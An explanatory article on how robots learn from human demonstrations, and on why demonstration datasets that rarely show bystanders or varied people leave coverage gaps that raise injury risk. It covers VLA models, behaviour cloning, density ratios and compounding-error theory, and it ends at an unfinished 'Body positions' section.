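# Coverage gaps in robot demonstration data and what they mean for safety

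## How robots learn from human demonstrations

Earlier robots followed hand-written instructions for each movement, but engineers increasingly build robots that learn tasks from recordings of people. Each recording, called a demonstration, contains camera images and the movements made during the task. Engineers use these demonstrations to train a policy, a function that turns what the robot senses into its next actions. Training adjusts the policy until its output resembles what the people did, so its behaviour in a given situation depends a good deal on whether the demonstrations included anything similar. Demonstrations tend to show a task going well with nobody in the way. Robots that work around people will meet other situations, and the safety concern is how they will behave in them.

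A robot arm is clearing a table after a meal, putting dishes in one bin and rubbish in another. As it swings a plate towards the bin, someone on the far side reaches across for their phone. A waiter would pause or pull the plate in without thinking, but the arm will do so only if its training or a separate safety mechanism makes it. Its policy may have learned from thousands of demonstrations in which nobody reached across the table.

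### From camera images to movement

The policy in such a robot is now often a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers start with a vision-language model, a network trained on many images and much text to answer questions about pictures, and train it further to output robot actions. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a current VLA in enough detail to follow the arm through the moment above. The model comes from Physical Intelligence, a company that began offering its latest models to outside developers in October 2026.

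The model takes in up to four camera views (one from the front, one from each wrist, and sometimes one from the rear), along with a few earlier frames from each. It also receives the robot's current joint positions and a text prompt with the overall task and, usually, the next step, such as picking up a plate. A vision-language model with about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) processes these inputs. A smaller network, the "action expert", takes the larger one's internal activations as input and produces an action chunk of 50 successive commands for the arm. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement in five passes. The robot executes the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model then computes a new chunk from new images.

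Most of the robots in these experiments run at 50 commands per second, so each executed stretch lasts 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. If the hand comes into view just after the cameras have taken their images, the commands for the rest of that stretch don't account for it. Computing the next chunk also takes time, and Ai and colleagues train the model to handle delays of up to 240 milliseconds, during which the arm continues with the old chunk. On these figures, about three quarters of a second can pass before any command from the policy reflects the hand, and a person can reach across a small table in less time than that.

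Once the hand appears in the images, the architecture processes it like any other object in view, such as the salt cellar. The vision-language model can very probably identify it as a hand, but the ability to move the robot's arm out of the hand's way has to be learned or programmed separately.

Some developers do not use a vision-language model. Generalist, a robotics company that announced its model GEN-1 in April 2026, trains from scratch on recordings of physical work. The broader term "embodied foundation model" covers both designs.

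### Behaviour cloning

The usual way to train a policy on demonstrations is behaviour cloning. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, explains the procedure in plain terms. The trainer feeds the model the robot's state and camera images from one point in a recording, has it predict the next actions, compares the prediction with what the person actually did, and changes the parameters to shrink the difference. In simplified notation, the objective that Ai and colleagues use is

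$$\max_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_{\theta}(A_i \mid O_i, C_i)$$

Here π is the policy and θ its parameters. The dataset holds *N* recorded moments. For the moment numbered *i*, *A* stands for the actions recorded over the next short stretch, *O* for the observations leading up to it, and *C* for the prompt. In words: choose the parameters that make the recorded actions as probable as possible, on average over the dataset, given what the sensors had registered and what the instruction was. (The π0.7 action expert optimises an approximation to this quantity.)

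The training objective averages over all recorded moments equally, which matters for safety because a kind of situation influences training in proportion to how often it occurs in the recordings. If one moment in ten thousand has a hand in the arm's way, a policy that handles those moments badly scores almost as well on the objective as one that handles them well. If no moment has a hand in the way, the objective places no direct constraint on what the policy does when one appears, and its behaviour depends on what carries over from the situations it did train on. That behaviour may turn out to be sensible, but nothing in training tests whether it is.

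The formula also has no term for consequences. It measures error as departure from the recorded movement, so a two-centimetre error counts the same whether it makes the robot hit a napkin or a person's wrist. A demonstrator who keeps the robot well away from people can teach caution indirectly, but only in episodes (single recorded attempts at a task) that have people in them.

Regularities in demonstration data can strongly shape a robot's behaviour. Ai and colleagues give a harmless example from clearing tables. In their demonstrations, rubbish always goes into the rubbish bin and dishes into the dish bin. They write that when a robot has always done the same thing in a given scene, a model will often ignore the instruction and repeat the usual action. They tested this by asking for the reverse sorting. π0.7 did significantly better than its predecessors, so better training can weaken this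 tendency.

### How people make demonstrations

In teleoperation, a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the robot's observations and actions. One common arrangement uses leader-follower arms: the operator moves a lightweight replica by hand, and the real arm copies its joint angles. Potter illustrates this with a person pouring water from a pitcher into a glass through a pair of robot arms. Operators can also use the controllers of a virtual-reality headset. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) used those of a Meta Quest 2, with the operator's hand setting the position and angle of the gripper. Operators can also control a whole humanoid robot. For BitRobot's *HIW500* (2026), a dataset of household chores, they controlled all 29 joints of a Unitree G1, which is sold commercially.

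Teleoperated data fits the robot exactly because the robot produced it. Potter says the biggest drawback of teleoperation is probably expense, since every hour of data requires a robot and a person to run it. Operators also often can't feel the object the robot is handling, which makes delicate work clumsy. Generalist also cites delay and poor visibility, and says teleoperation naturally produces slower, less fluid movement.

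Hand-held grippers let people collect demonstrations without a robot. A person carries or wears a gripper fitted with sensors and does the task with it. Generalist uses wearable pincers called "data hands", which capture small movements along with images, according to the news report *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. Khazatsky and colleagues point out that tools of this sort provide images only from the wrist, and that a motion that suits a human arm may not suit a robot's.

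The loosest kind of demonstration is video of people working with their own hands. In November 2026 the chip company NVIDIA released Human-1M, a collection that pairs first-person video with continuous tracking of the head and hands. O'Shei (2026) notes in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that such video lacks the joint forces, touch signals and motor limits of any particular robot. The tracking makes it feasible to convert the movements for a particular robot, but that doesn't establish how much of the skill carries over.

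### The datasets

Researchers who study the contents of robot training data work mostly from public collections. The best known is *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023), which combines existing datasets in a common format. Companies publish less of their own data, though several now state its size. Xiaomi (2026), the electronics manufacturer, gives figures for both the hand-held and the robot data used to train its model Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

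| Dataset | Described by | Size | Where and how people recorded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | O'Neill and colleagues | Over 1 million episodes on 22 types of robot | 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories; methods vary |
| DROID | Khazatsky and colleagues | 76,000 episodes, 350 hours | 564 scenes in 52 buildings; headset controllers |
| HIW500 | BitRobot | Over 500 hours | Real homes in Southeast Asia; whole-body teleoperation of a humanoid |
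| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Xiaomi | 100,000 hours, plus over 7,200 hours on robots | Hand-held grippers in over 1,700 scenarios; robots in real homes |
| GEN-1 | Generalist | Over 500,000 hours | Wearable devices on people doing everyday and manual activities |
| Human-1M | O'Shei | 100,000 hours public, from a corpus of 1 million | First-person video with head and hand tracking |

Episodes and hours are different units, and neither measures variety. A DROID episode lasts about 17 seconds on average. Khazatsky and colleagues count roughly 300 distinct scenes in the whole of Open X-Embodiment, fewer than in DROID, which has under a tenth as many episodes. RT-1, an earlier teleoperated dataset from Google, has 130,000 episodes from two scenes. Many of the tasks are also similar. O'Neill and colleagues find that most skills in their pool are forms of picking something up and putting it down.

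The private collections are far larger and consist mostly of data recorded without robots. Generalist's half a million hours is more than 1,400 times the length of DROID and includes no robot data. Generalist adds robot data afterwards, using about one hour per task in the results it reports. Xiaomi has about fourteen times as much data from hand-held devices as from its own robots. Generalist has since said in *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* that its recordings come from homes, warehouses and factories, among other places. Outsiders can learn from this where people wore the devices, but very little about who else was present or what went wrong. They also can't examine the 900,000 hours that NVIDIA has kept, whereas anyone can go through DROID frame by frame.

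Large-scale teleoperation also continues, much of it in China. *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (Zhang, 2026) describes a training facility of nearly 6,000 square metres, with more than 150 robots and more than 30 scenarios covering home, retail, industrial and medical settings. The centre that runs it also publishes RoboMIND, a dataset of over 300,000 two-armed episodes. Humanoid.guide's *RoboMIND humanoid dataset surpasses 20 million downloads* reports that more than 70 such training grounds were operating nationwide by the end of June 2026. It also cites an industry estimate that the country has about 500,000 hours of usable physical interaction data, though this total is rough because "usable" has no standard definition.

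### Why collectors prefer tidy episodes

Behaviour cloning gives developers their first reason to leave mistakes out of the data, because a policy that imitates its data will imitate the mistakes too. Ai and colleagues warn that naive training on episodes of mixed quality produces a model that averages good and bad ways of doing a task. The simplest remedy is to record only competent work, but they kept failed and clumsy episodes and labelled each with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. At run time, they prompted the model for quality 5 and no mistakes. It outperformed versions trained without the labels or without the recordings of earlier models performing tasks. They call their heavy use of such data a significant departure from classic vision-language-action (VLA) training, which is fair evidence that developers have usually made little use of it.

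Cost also favors easy tasks. All teleoperated data costs money to collect, but Potter believes only a fraction of it ends up being useful for training. A task that an operator can set up quickly, finish cleanly and repeat yields more usable episodes per day than one that keeps going wrong. DROID's published total reflects this preference for clean episodes. It counts only the 76,000 attempts that collectors marked as successful, though the release also includes about 16,000 unsuccessful ones.

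Collecting demonstrations can also be dangerous. Khazatsky and colleagues mention safety among the difficulties of moving robots out of the laboratory. *Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) states that hardware and safety limits confine robot teleoperation to laboratories, which is too strong as a general claim because HIW500 and part of DROID come from real homes. Still, an operator responsible for a moving arm has every reason to keep other people out of its reach, and few would ask a volunteer to put a hand in its path for a recording. DROID's protocol also aims to keep the operator out of the recording, listing "teleoperator in camera view" among the common mistakes to prevent.

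Some collectors try to make their demonstration data less repetitive. AGIBOT, a Chinese robot maker, calls conventional datasets repetitive and advertises its AGIBOT WORLD 2026 dataset as free-form collection in homes and commercial spaces. DROID's software picked each task at random from a list for the scene, so that operators would not drift towards the easy ones. It also told them from time to time to move the robot's base, change the lighting, or add and remove objects. These measures vary the data in the ways their designers had in mind. Khazatsky and colleagues analyse DROID's diversity by task, object, scene, camera viewpoint, and the positions around the robot at which it touches things, none of which concerns people near the robot.

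## What coverage means

DROID's scenes and camera angles are varied, but whether it is good training data for a robot that works around people depends on where the robot will work. A care home has wheelchairs, walking frames and residents who may not step aside, while a fenced-off picking cell in a warehouse has nobody in it for most of the day. The same recordings could represent the picking cell well and the care home badly.

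A deployment distribution is how often each situation occurs where the robot is used. Coverage is how well the training data represents the situations in a stated deployment distribution. A coverage gap is a kind of situation that is missing from the data, or much rarer in it than its frequency or danger in deployment warrants.

Some published coverage scores don't account for the deployment distribution. *Leveraging VR Robot Games to Facilitate Data Collection for Embodied Intelligence Tasks* (2026) divides the range of each measured quantity, such as the robot's position along one axis, into 20 equal bins and counts the share of bins with at least one sample. Seventeen episodes are enough to score about 88% or higher. The scores are a reasonable check that the robot moved through most of its range, but the robot-position score would be the same whether a bystander stood next to the robot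 in every episode or in none.

### Occurrence, frequency and response

"Coverage" can mean several properties of a dataset, and a robot clearing a table needs data with all of them to handle a hand crossing its path.

The weakest kind of coverage is occurrence, which means that a situation, such as a hand in the robot's path, appears somewhere in the recordings. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) gives a way to measure it. An analyst lists the combinations of attributes that occur in operation and computes the share that never appear in training. A score of 0 means that training included every combination, and 1 means that it included none. A single example is enough for a combination to count as present.

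Frequency is a stricter test, because a single example has almost no influence on behaviour cloning. It compares a situation's share of the data with its share of deployment.

The last property is whether the data contains the right response. Suppose a colleague's hand crosses the path in 500 episodes, but the colleague always pulls back in time and the operator never slows down. The situation is then common in the data, and the policy learns to keep going. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure this kind of gap by dividing how often the best policy would be in a given situation and take a given action by how often that pair occurs in the data. If the best policy would stop for the hand and no recording shows the arm stopping, the ratio is infinite, however many recordings include a hand. Analysts have to approximate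 this ratio because, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, computing it exactly would require knowing the best policy, and nobody does.

A policy can fail badly in a situation that its training data covers well. In a small experiment for *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained several kinds of policy to pick up a green ball with a low-cost arm. The arm's resting pose should be among the best-covered situations in such data, since the task starts from it. But the recordings also contained the operator's pause before moving, and one kind of policy trained on them never left the resting pose in 96% of its rollouts (runs of a trained policy). After Cowling cut the pauses from the data and retrained matching versions of that policy, successes rose from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70.

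### Size, diversity and quality

Descriptions of robot datasets usually emphasise how large, varied or well executed they are, but a dataset can improve in any of these ways without its coverage increasing.

Dataset size is the easiest property to distinguish from coverage. Ten thousand more episodes recorded at an empty table don't teach a policy what to do when a hand is there. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) kept the number of demonstrations fixed but replaced some repeats of the usual route with different routes to the same goal. They prove that if the new demonstrations resemble deployment more closely than the old ones do, mixing in any share of them brings the whole dataset closer to deployment, which improves coverage without adding data. *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026) cites evidence that collecting more demonstrations can add redundancy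 and behaviours that make the policy worse, even when every episode succeeds.

Diversity is harder to separate from coverage, because varied data often does cover more. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built three training sets of equal size from one large collection. The first came from a tenth of the scenarios, the second from the tenth of the tasks most relevant to the test, and the third from a tenth of the episodes in every task. After further training on the test tasks, the policies scored 0.33, 0.36 and 0.46 out of 1, respectively. But they also found that variety in how fast different operators worked made learning harder. *OneDemo* (2026), which generates many demonstrations from a single recorded one, separates diversity from coverage more cleanly. Across nine tasks, the generated data spanned almost exactly the same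 range of object positions as an existing dataset (the ratio averaged 1.003), but the robot's movements varied less. Policies trained on the generated data succeeded more often. Very diverse data can also leave gaps in coverage. For example, recordings from 500 different kitchens would not cover a kitchen with a child in it if all 500 were empty.

A demonstration is usually considered high quality if the operator finished the task smoothly. Every episode in a dataset can meet this standard even if none of them shows a person. Filtering for quality can also reduce coverage, because a clumsy episode in which the operator catches a slipping plate may be the only one that shows a plate slipping. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that choosing demonstrations by intuitive measures of quality sometimes produced worse policies than choosing them at random.

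### The density ratio

Frequency has a simple mathematical form. For each situation *s*, divide its share of deployment by its share of the data:

$$w(s) = \frac{p_{\text{deploy}}(s)}{p_{\text{data}}(s)}$$

The density ratio is a situation's share of deployment divided by its share of the data. It is 1 when the situation is equally common in both, 100 when its share of the data is a hundredth of its share of deployment, and infinite when it occurs in deployment but never in the data.

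The ratio limits how much worse a policy can do in deployment than on its data. Let *e(s)* be the policy's error rate in situation *s*. Then

$$\sum_s p_{\text{deploy}}(s)\,e(s) \;\le\; \Big(\max_s w(s)\Big) \sum_s p_{\text{data}}(s)\,e(s)$$

The left side is the average error in deployment, and the sum on the right is the average error on the data. The bound follows from replacing each deployment share with the data share times *w(s)*, then replacing every *w(s)* with the largest one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) states a general version and calls it error translation under coverage.

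This comparison of errors assumes that the right response to a situation is the same in both places. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines covariate shift as the case where this holds and only the frequencies of situations differ. Its example is medical data from two hospitals whose patients differ in age and background, but where the same symptoms indicate the same disease. The assumption will not always hold for robots. Passing half a metre from someone may be fine in a workshop but wrong in a dementia ward, and a density ratio of 1 would then be falsely reassuring.

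Suppose a hand is in the arm's path in 0.01% of the data and 1% of deployment, so the density ratio is 100. A policy that always fails in this situation adds only 0.01 percentage points to its average error on the data, but it fails in 1% of deployment. If it makes no other mistakes, the bound is exact, because 0.01% times 100 is 1%.

Real policies make other mistakes too. Suppose this one also fails in 1% of ordinary situations. Its average error on the data is then 1.01%, while an otherwise identical policy that handled hands perfectly would score just under 1.00%. Few developers would notice the difference. In deployment, the two policies fail in 1.99% and 0.99% of situations. The bound doesn't help here, because 100 times 1.01% is more than 100%. It can guarantee safety when the ratios are small, but once some are large, it usually shows only that the error rate could be high.

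Developers can partly correct for uneven frequencies through importance weighting, which weights each recorded example by its density ratio. Liu and colleagues study how to do this when the ratio has no upper limit, which can happen even if no situation is entirely missing. Weighting can't make up for situations with no recorded examples. If a situation has only a handful, giving them 100 times the weight makes the policy depend heavily on the details of those few episodes.

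Testing on held-out demonstrations, which are recordings kept back from training, doesn't expose the problem either, because they come from the same collection and share its gaps. In Cowling's experiment, the kind of policy that so rarely moved had the lowest error on held-out demonstrations but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. That ranking is partly an artefact, because Cowling scored different policies over different lengths of movement. But two other policies, scored over the same length, had almost identical errors and succeeded in 38% and 73% of rollouts. Nearly all of the difference came from whether the arm started. Among rollouts in which it did start, held-out error tracked success well for the weaker of the two. This is one task on one cheap arm, but the pattern makes sense. Held-out demonstrations can measure skill at what people demonstrated, and the demonstrators never stayed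 still for 30 seconds.

### Weighting situations by harm

Like the behaviour-cloning objective, an error rate leaves out consequences. To include them, give each failure a severity *h(s)* and add up the expected harm:

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_s p_{\text{deploy}}(s)\,e(s)\,h(s)$$

Suppose an ordinary failure causes 1 unit of harm and hitting a hand causes 1,000. With the error rates above, ordinary situations contribute 0.99 × 0.01 × 1, or about 0.01 units, and hands contribute 0.01 × 1 × 1,000, or 10 units. Hands therefore account for about 99.9% of the expected harm, even though they make up only 1% of what the robot meets. People will disagree about which severities to choose, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. With a severity of only 10, hands would still account for about 91% of the expected harm.

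The definition of a coverage gap includes danger as well as frequency because a representative dataset can still contain too few examples of a rare, dangerous event. Suppose a person falls in front of the robot once in 100,000 episodes of real use. A representative dataset of 100,000 episodes would contain about one fall. Its density ratio would be 1, but the policy would learn almost nothing about falls. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) argue in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* that datasets in general need enough examples from the less common categories for a system to handle them well, even when the data matches the frequencies of deployment.

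### How combinations thin out

The count for one attribute can seem adequate even when most of its combinations with other attributes have no episodes. Suppose 100 episodes in a dataset of 100,000 include a wheelchair user. Spread evenly over 50 tasks, those episodes amount to two per task. If the person might approach from any of four directions in three kinds of lighting, there are 600 combinations of task, direction and lighting. The 100 episodes can cover at most 100 of these, so at least 500 have no episode with a wheelchair user.

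Asudeh and colleagues turn this into a procedure. They describe each item in a dataset by a set of attributes and define the coverage of a combination of attributes as the number of items that match it. A combination is covered if that number reaches a threshold, and they suggest about 30 as a rule of thumb. By this standard, the dataset's 100 episodes with wheelchair users are enough to cover wheelchair users overall, but not the combination of wheelchair users with a typical one of the 50 tasks. If a combination is uncovered, so is every more specific combination within it, so an analyst only needs to list the broadest uncovered ones. In a test on criminal records, they showed that a classifier with acceptable accuracy on a random test set could do badly on minority groups, and that adding data for those groups improved its performance.

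The threshold of 30 comes from survey statistics, and a robot policy might need many more examples, or fewer. Counting also treats each combination separately, but what a policy learns about a wheelchair beside the dishwasher may well help it beside the sofa. If so, the count understates how useful two episodes per task are. Asudeh and colleagues also rely on a human expert to choose the attributes and rule out impossible combinations. If nobody lists wheelchairs as an attribute, the analysis will not show that they are missing.

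### Compounding error

The situations so far came from outside the robot, but a policy also creates situations through its own movements. Say the gripper closes a centimetre too high on a plate and the plate tilts. The operators gripped their plates properly, so no demonstration contains a tilted plate, and the next action is more likely to be wrong as well. Researchers use the term compounding error for small mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states and grow there. It can happen even in the room where people recorded the demonstrations. *RESample* (2025) argues that demonstration data is limited both by its finite size and by its lack of recoveries after deviations.

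The classical analysis is in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A task has *T* steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The policy's error rate *ε* is the probability that it picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. Then the policy's total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most

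$$T^2 \varepsilon$$

With *T* = 200 and *ε* = 0.001, the extra cost can be as high as 40, out of a possible 200. (At π0.7's pace, 200 decisions take 60 to 100 seconds.)

The worst case shows how an error rate of one in a thousand can lead to an average of 40 mistakes per episode. An average error rate of 0.001 over 200 steps allows 0.2 mistakes per episode. Suppose these all fall on the first step, so that one episode in five starts with a mistake, and each one puts the robot somewhere the demonstrator never went. The policy can then fail at every later step without raising *ε*, which counts only errors in states the demonstrator visited. If it does, a fifth of the episodes have 200 mistakes each, which averages to 40 per episode.

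If the demonstrator also provides the right action in the states that the policy itself reaches, as in algorithms that collect corrections, Ross and colleagues get a much better bound:

$$u\,T \varepsilon$$

Here *ε* is the error rate in the policy's own states, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. When a mistake is easy to correct, *u* may be about 1, and the extra cost is at most 0.2 instead of 40. When a mistake is impossible to correct, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound returns to 40. A bad grip on a plate is usually easy to correct, but a blow to someone's face is closer to the impossible case because no later movement undoes it. The classical theory's guarantee is therefore weakest for the errors that matter most for safety.

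Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, connect these bounds to the density ratio, which is how often the policy visits a state divided by how often the demonstrator does. If *C* is the largest such ratio, the extra cost is at most the smaller of *TCuε* and *T*²*ε*. With *u* = 1 and the numbers above, this bound is 2 when *C* is 10. It reaches 40 when *C* is 200 and stays there for larger *C*, because *T*²*ε* is then the smaller expression. *C* is infinite if the policy reaches a state that the demonstrator never visited. Spencer and colleagues call this the hard regime when the policy also can't represent the demonstrator's behaviour exactly. They found that common benchmarks of the time were in an easy regime, where plain behaviour cloning did very well, so good results on those benchmarks are weak evidence of how errors compound on real robots.

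Later theory moves the classical result in both directions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that extra cost need grow only in proportion to *T*, without any corrections, and need not grow with *T* at all if the total possible cost stays fixed as the task gets longer. They assume that:

- training maximises the log-probability of the recorded actions, as the behaviour-cloning objective for VLAs does;
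- the policy uses the same parameters at every step;
- the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state;
- some setting of the parameters reproduces the demonstrator exactly.

VLAs satisfy the first two conditions, at least approximately. Human operators don't satisfy the third, and Foster and colleagues prove that when the demonstrator's behavior varies, growth with the square of *T* is sometimes unavoidable.

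Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion for robots. The earlier bounds are based on how often the policy picks exactly the demonstrator's action. That works for chess moves, but a joint angle is continuous, so a policy will almost never match it exactly. For continuous actions, Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems in which the errors of any smooth, deterministic policy grow exponentially with the length of the task, even though disturbances in the system die out by themselves. Exponential growth is far worse than growth with the square of the task's length. A deviation that grows by 5% per step is about 17,000 times as large after 200 steps. The errors grow this way because the demonstrations fit two different systems, and a policy that imitates well enough to be stable in one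 is unstable in the other.

This is a worst case, and current robots have features that avoid it. Simchowitz and colleagues find that policies do better if they generate actions by refining random noise, or if they commit to several actions at a time. π0.7 does both. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that committing to long enough chunks of actions prevents errors from growing exponentially, if the system is stable when the robot carries out commands without new observations. They argue that this is common in practice, because a fast low-level controller keeps the arm on its commanded path. However, longer chunks also delay the arm's reaction to a hand.

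For systems that are not stable in this way, Zhang and colleagues prove that small random disturbances during some demonstrations are enough, because the recordings then show how the demonstrator gets back on course. They also note that expert data covers the expert's own behaviour perfectly, with a density ratio of 1 everywhere, yet errors can still compound exponentially. To prevent this, the data must also include states just beside the expert's path.

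These results all concern a policy running in the environment where people demonstrated the task. A robot moved from a laboratory to a care home faces both compounding error and the differences between the two places. A resident's unexpected reach may push the robot into an unfamiliar state, and its own mistakes may then carry it further from the demonstrated states.

### The argument in four premises

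The case for treating missing demonstrations as a safety problem rests on four premises:

1. Robot demonstration data has coverage gaps that involve people. It contains few bystanders, fewer people of kinds that are rare where collectors work, few unusual body positions, and few near-misses (events in which a correction or luck narrowly prevented harmful contact).
2. Policies behave less reliably in situations where their data is thin.
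3. Other protections, such as safety filters that override dangerous commands and limits on speed and force, do not catch all of the resulting errors.
4. Better data would reduce the harm that remains.

If all four premises are true, people missing from the recordings face a higher risk of injury from these robots, and developers can lower that risk by changing what they record or generate. Someone could accept the first three premises and reject the fourth, perhaps because the missing data is too dangerous or expensive to collect, or because a slower arm would prevent more injuries for less money.

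A policy doesn't necessarily fail wherever its data has a gap, so the second premise shouldn't be taken for granted. The density-ratio bound only limits how large the error can be, and a policy may make no errors even when the bound is infinite. Jiang and Xie show why in a related problem, using recordings of one policy to estimate how well another would perform. If the model uses a limited set of features, the data only has to cover the features that matter in deployment, which it can do even when the density ratio is infinite. If a policy has learned to steer around salt cellars, jugs and chair backs, and represents them and a hand alike as obstacles, it may steer around the hand even though its data contains none, but those examples wouldn't have taught it that the hand might move.

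## People and body positions missing from the data

The first premise is that demonstration data contains few people and that some kinds of people hardly appear. Checking this starts with people's roles in a recording, because someone can contribute to a dataset without being in view.

### Demonstrators, partners and bystanders

A demonstrator produces the movements the policy learns to copy, either by teleoperating the robot or by doing the task while wearing sensors. A partner works with the robot, for example by handing it a plate or pointing to a shelf. A bystander is near the robot but has no part in its task, such as someone reaching across the table for a phone.

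A policy could learn from many people's demonstrations without a person appearing in any training image. DROID had 50 demonstrators on three continents, which varies the movements, but its protocol tries to keep the demonstrator out of the camera images.

First-person video, such as NVIDIA's Human-1M, shows the demonstrator's own hands almost all the time. When developers convert the video for a robot, those hands stand for the robot's grippers, so the robot learns from them how to move, not what to avoid. Even a very large collection of first-person video may contain few examples of another person's hand coming in from the far side of the table, which the robot would need to avoid.

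The demonstrator's body also affects which movements are recorded. Someone who works from a wheelchair reaches a shelf from below, and a tall person reaches it from above. A narrow range of demonstrators mainly affects how well the robot does its tasks. The range of partners and bystanders in the data has more effect on whom it might hit.

### How often people appear

There seems to be no published count of how many episodes in the main public datasets show anyone other than the demonstrator. The papers that describe these datasets analyse other properties. O'Neill and colleagues break Open X-Embodiment down by robot, scene, skill and object, using a language model to extract the skills and objects from the written instructions. This method would miss bystanders even if there were many, because an instruction to put a cup in the sink doesn't mention who is standing nearby. Khazatsky and colleagues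 used a vision-language model to classify an image from each DROID scene by type of room, such as kitchen or bedroom. They could have used it to check for people too, but they report only room types. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey, compares datasets by arm, number of robot types, size, tasks, sensors and several other properties, but has no column for people.

Without a count, the evidence comes from researchers who know the datasets well. Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) write in *HABIT* that collectors usually record robot data with no people present. Zhou, Zong and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *HARP-Bench* about benchmarks, the standard tests for robot policies. Of the seven benchmarks they compare with their own, four test manipulation without any active person in the workspace, two include people but leave out the robot's detailed movements, and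 one includes both but lacks the camera images that a VLA needs. Each team was building something to fill the gap and so had a reason to stress it, but DROID's protocol supports their statements.

One exception is HABIT, which has a person in each of its 10,563 episodes. The *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes another, Humanoid Everyday, a dataset of about 10,300 episodes whose tasks include interaction between people and humanoid robots. Even if every Humanoid Everyday episode showed a person, the two datasets together would have only about 2% as many episodes with people as Open X-Embodiment has in total.

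Some older datasets also record people and robots together, but they don't show the robot adjusting to anyone. Song and colleagues describe one in which the person operates the robot as an assistive tool, and another in which the robot follows a fixed script while the person moves around it. A policy trained on the scripted recordings would learn to continue regardless of what the person did.

The premise is therefore well supported for the widely used public datasets, though the evidence is how people collected the data, not measurements of it. It is much less certain for recordings from real homes and workplaces, such as HIW500 and the large company collections. Some of the people who live and work there probably appear on camera, but outsiders can't tell how many or how the robots responded to them.

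### What the documentation records

Checking whether a dataset covers older people or people with dark skin requires a record of who appears in it. DROID's metadata includes an ID for the data collector and the name of the building, but has no field for anyone's age, height, skin tone, disability or clothing.

Knowing how many people demonstrated the tasks doesn't tell us how varied they were. *RoboDojo* (2026) had four operators share the 100 demonstrations for each real-world task, to vary behaviour and reduce the influence of any one person's habits. Four operators may be enough for that purpose, but they could all be about the same age and height.

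HABIT's documentation gives some details about the people on camera. Song and colleagues used about ten people with different builds and varied the colour of their clothes within each task. They also give heights and weights for the three who took part in tests of unfamiliar body shapes.

Detailed records can compromise privacy, because a note of someone's disability is sensitive, especially when it is attached to a video of them. A summary of the whole group avoids this problem, but it can't show which combinations are missing, such as older people in kitchens.

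### Why collectors leave people out

Quality control can discourage collectors from recording people. For *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), staff review the videos and mark irregularities in twelve categories, including unintended contact. The operators work in a quiet room to limit distractions. The filters in *RoboDojo* check whether the operator hesitated too much. These rules make sense for a robot that works alone, but an operator who stops for five seconds while a colleague walks past could fail a check for hesitation, even though a robot in a shared kitchen should stop in that situation.

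Consent is another reason some people are missing from the data. Everyone filmed for HABIT is a full-time employee who signed a consent form, and three internal reviewers assessed the risks before recording began. The form explains that the dataset is public and that nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded. An employee has time to think this over, but it is much harder to get meaningful consent from a visitor who crosses the kitchen for four seconds, or from a care-home resident with dementia. The simplest way to respect their privacy is to keep them out of shot.

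Blurring faces removes some of this difficulty. Song and colleagues retrained one of their models on blurred recordings, and its success changed by at most one trial in 20 on each of six tasks. But blurring leaves a person's build, clothes and way of moving visible, so someone who knows the person might still recognise them.

Recruitment further narrows the range of people in the data. Khazatsky and colleagues name DROID's data collectors, all of whom are also authors of the paper. Robotics laboratories and companies employ working-age adults, so a project that films its own staff will record no children and very few frail people. Asking an 85-year-old to stand beside a moving robot arm would require a much stronger safety case than asking a colleague.

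Researchers sometimes have volunteers play the people missing from the data. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a university car park in Montréal. The volunteers were graduate students who swapped equipment during each session, and none used a mobility aid in daily life. The images show what the equipment looks like, but a student new to a wheelchair may not turn, brake or reach from it the way someone who has used one for ten years does.

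The number of sites matters too, because recording for longer at one site mostly captures the same people. HABIT comes from a single environment, which its creators list as a limitation. *From Learning to Relearning* (Hurtado, Londoño and Valada, 2021) argues that simulations and controlled experiments can't contain enough information about different groups of people for a robot that has to move among them. It also warns that robots that learn from real human behaviour can pick up people's prejudices. If demonstrators stay farther from some people than from others, recording more of those encounters will teach the robot to do the same.

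### Body positions

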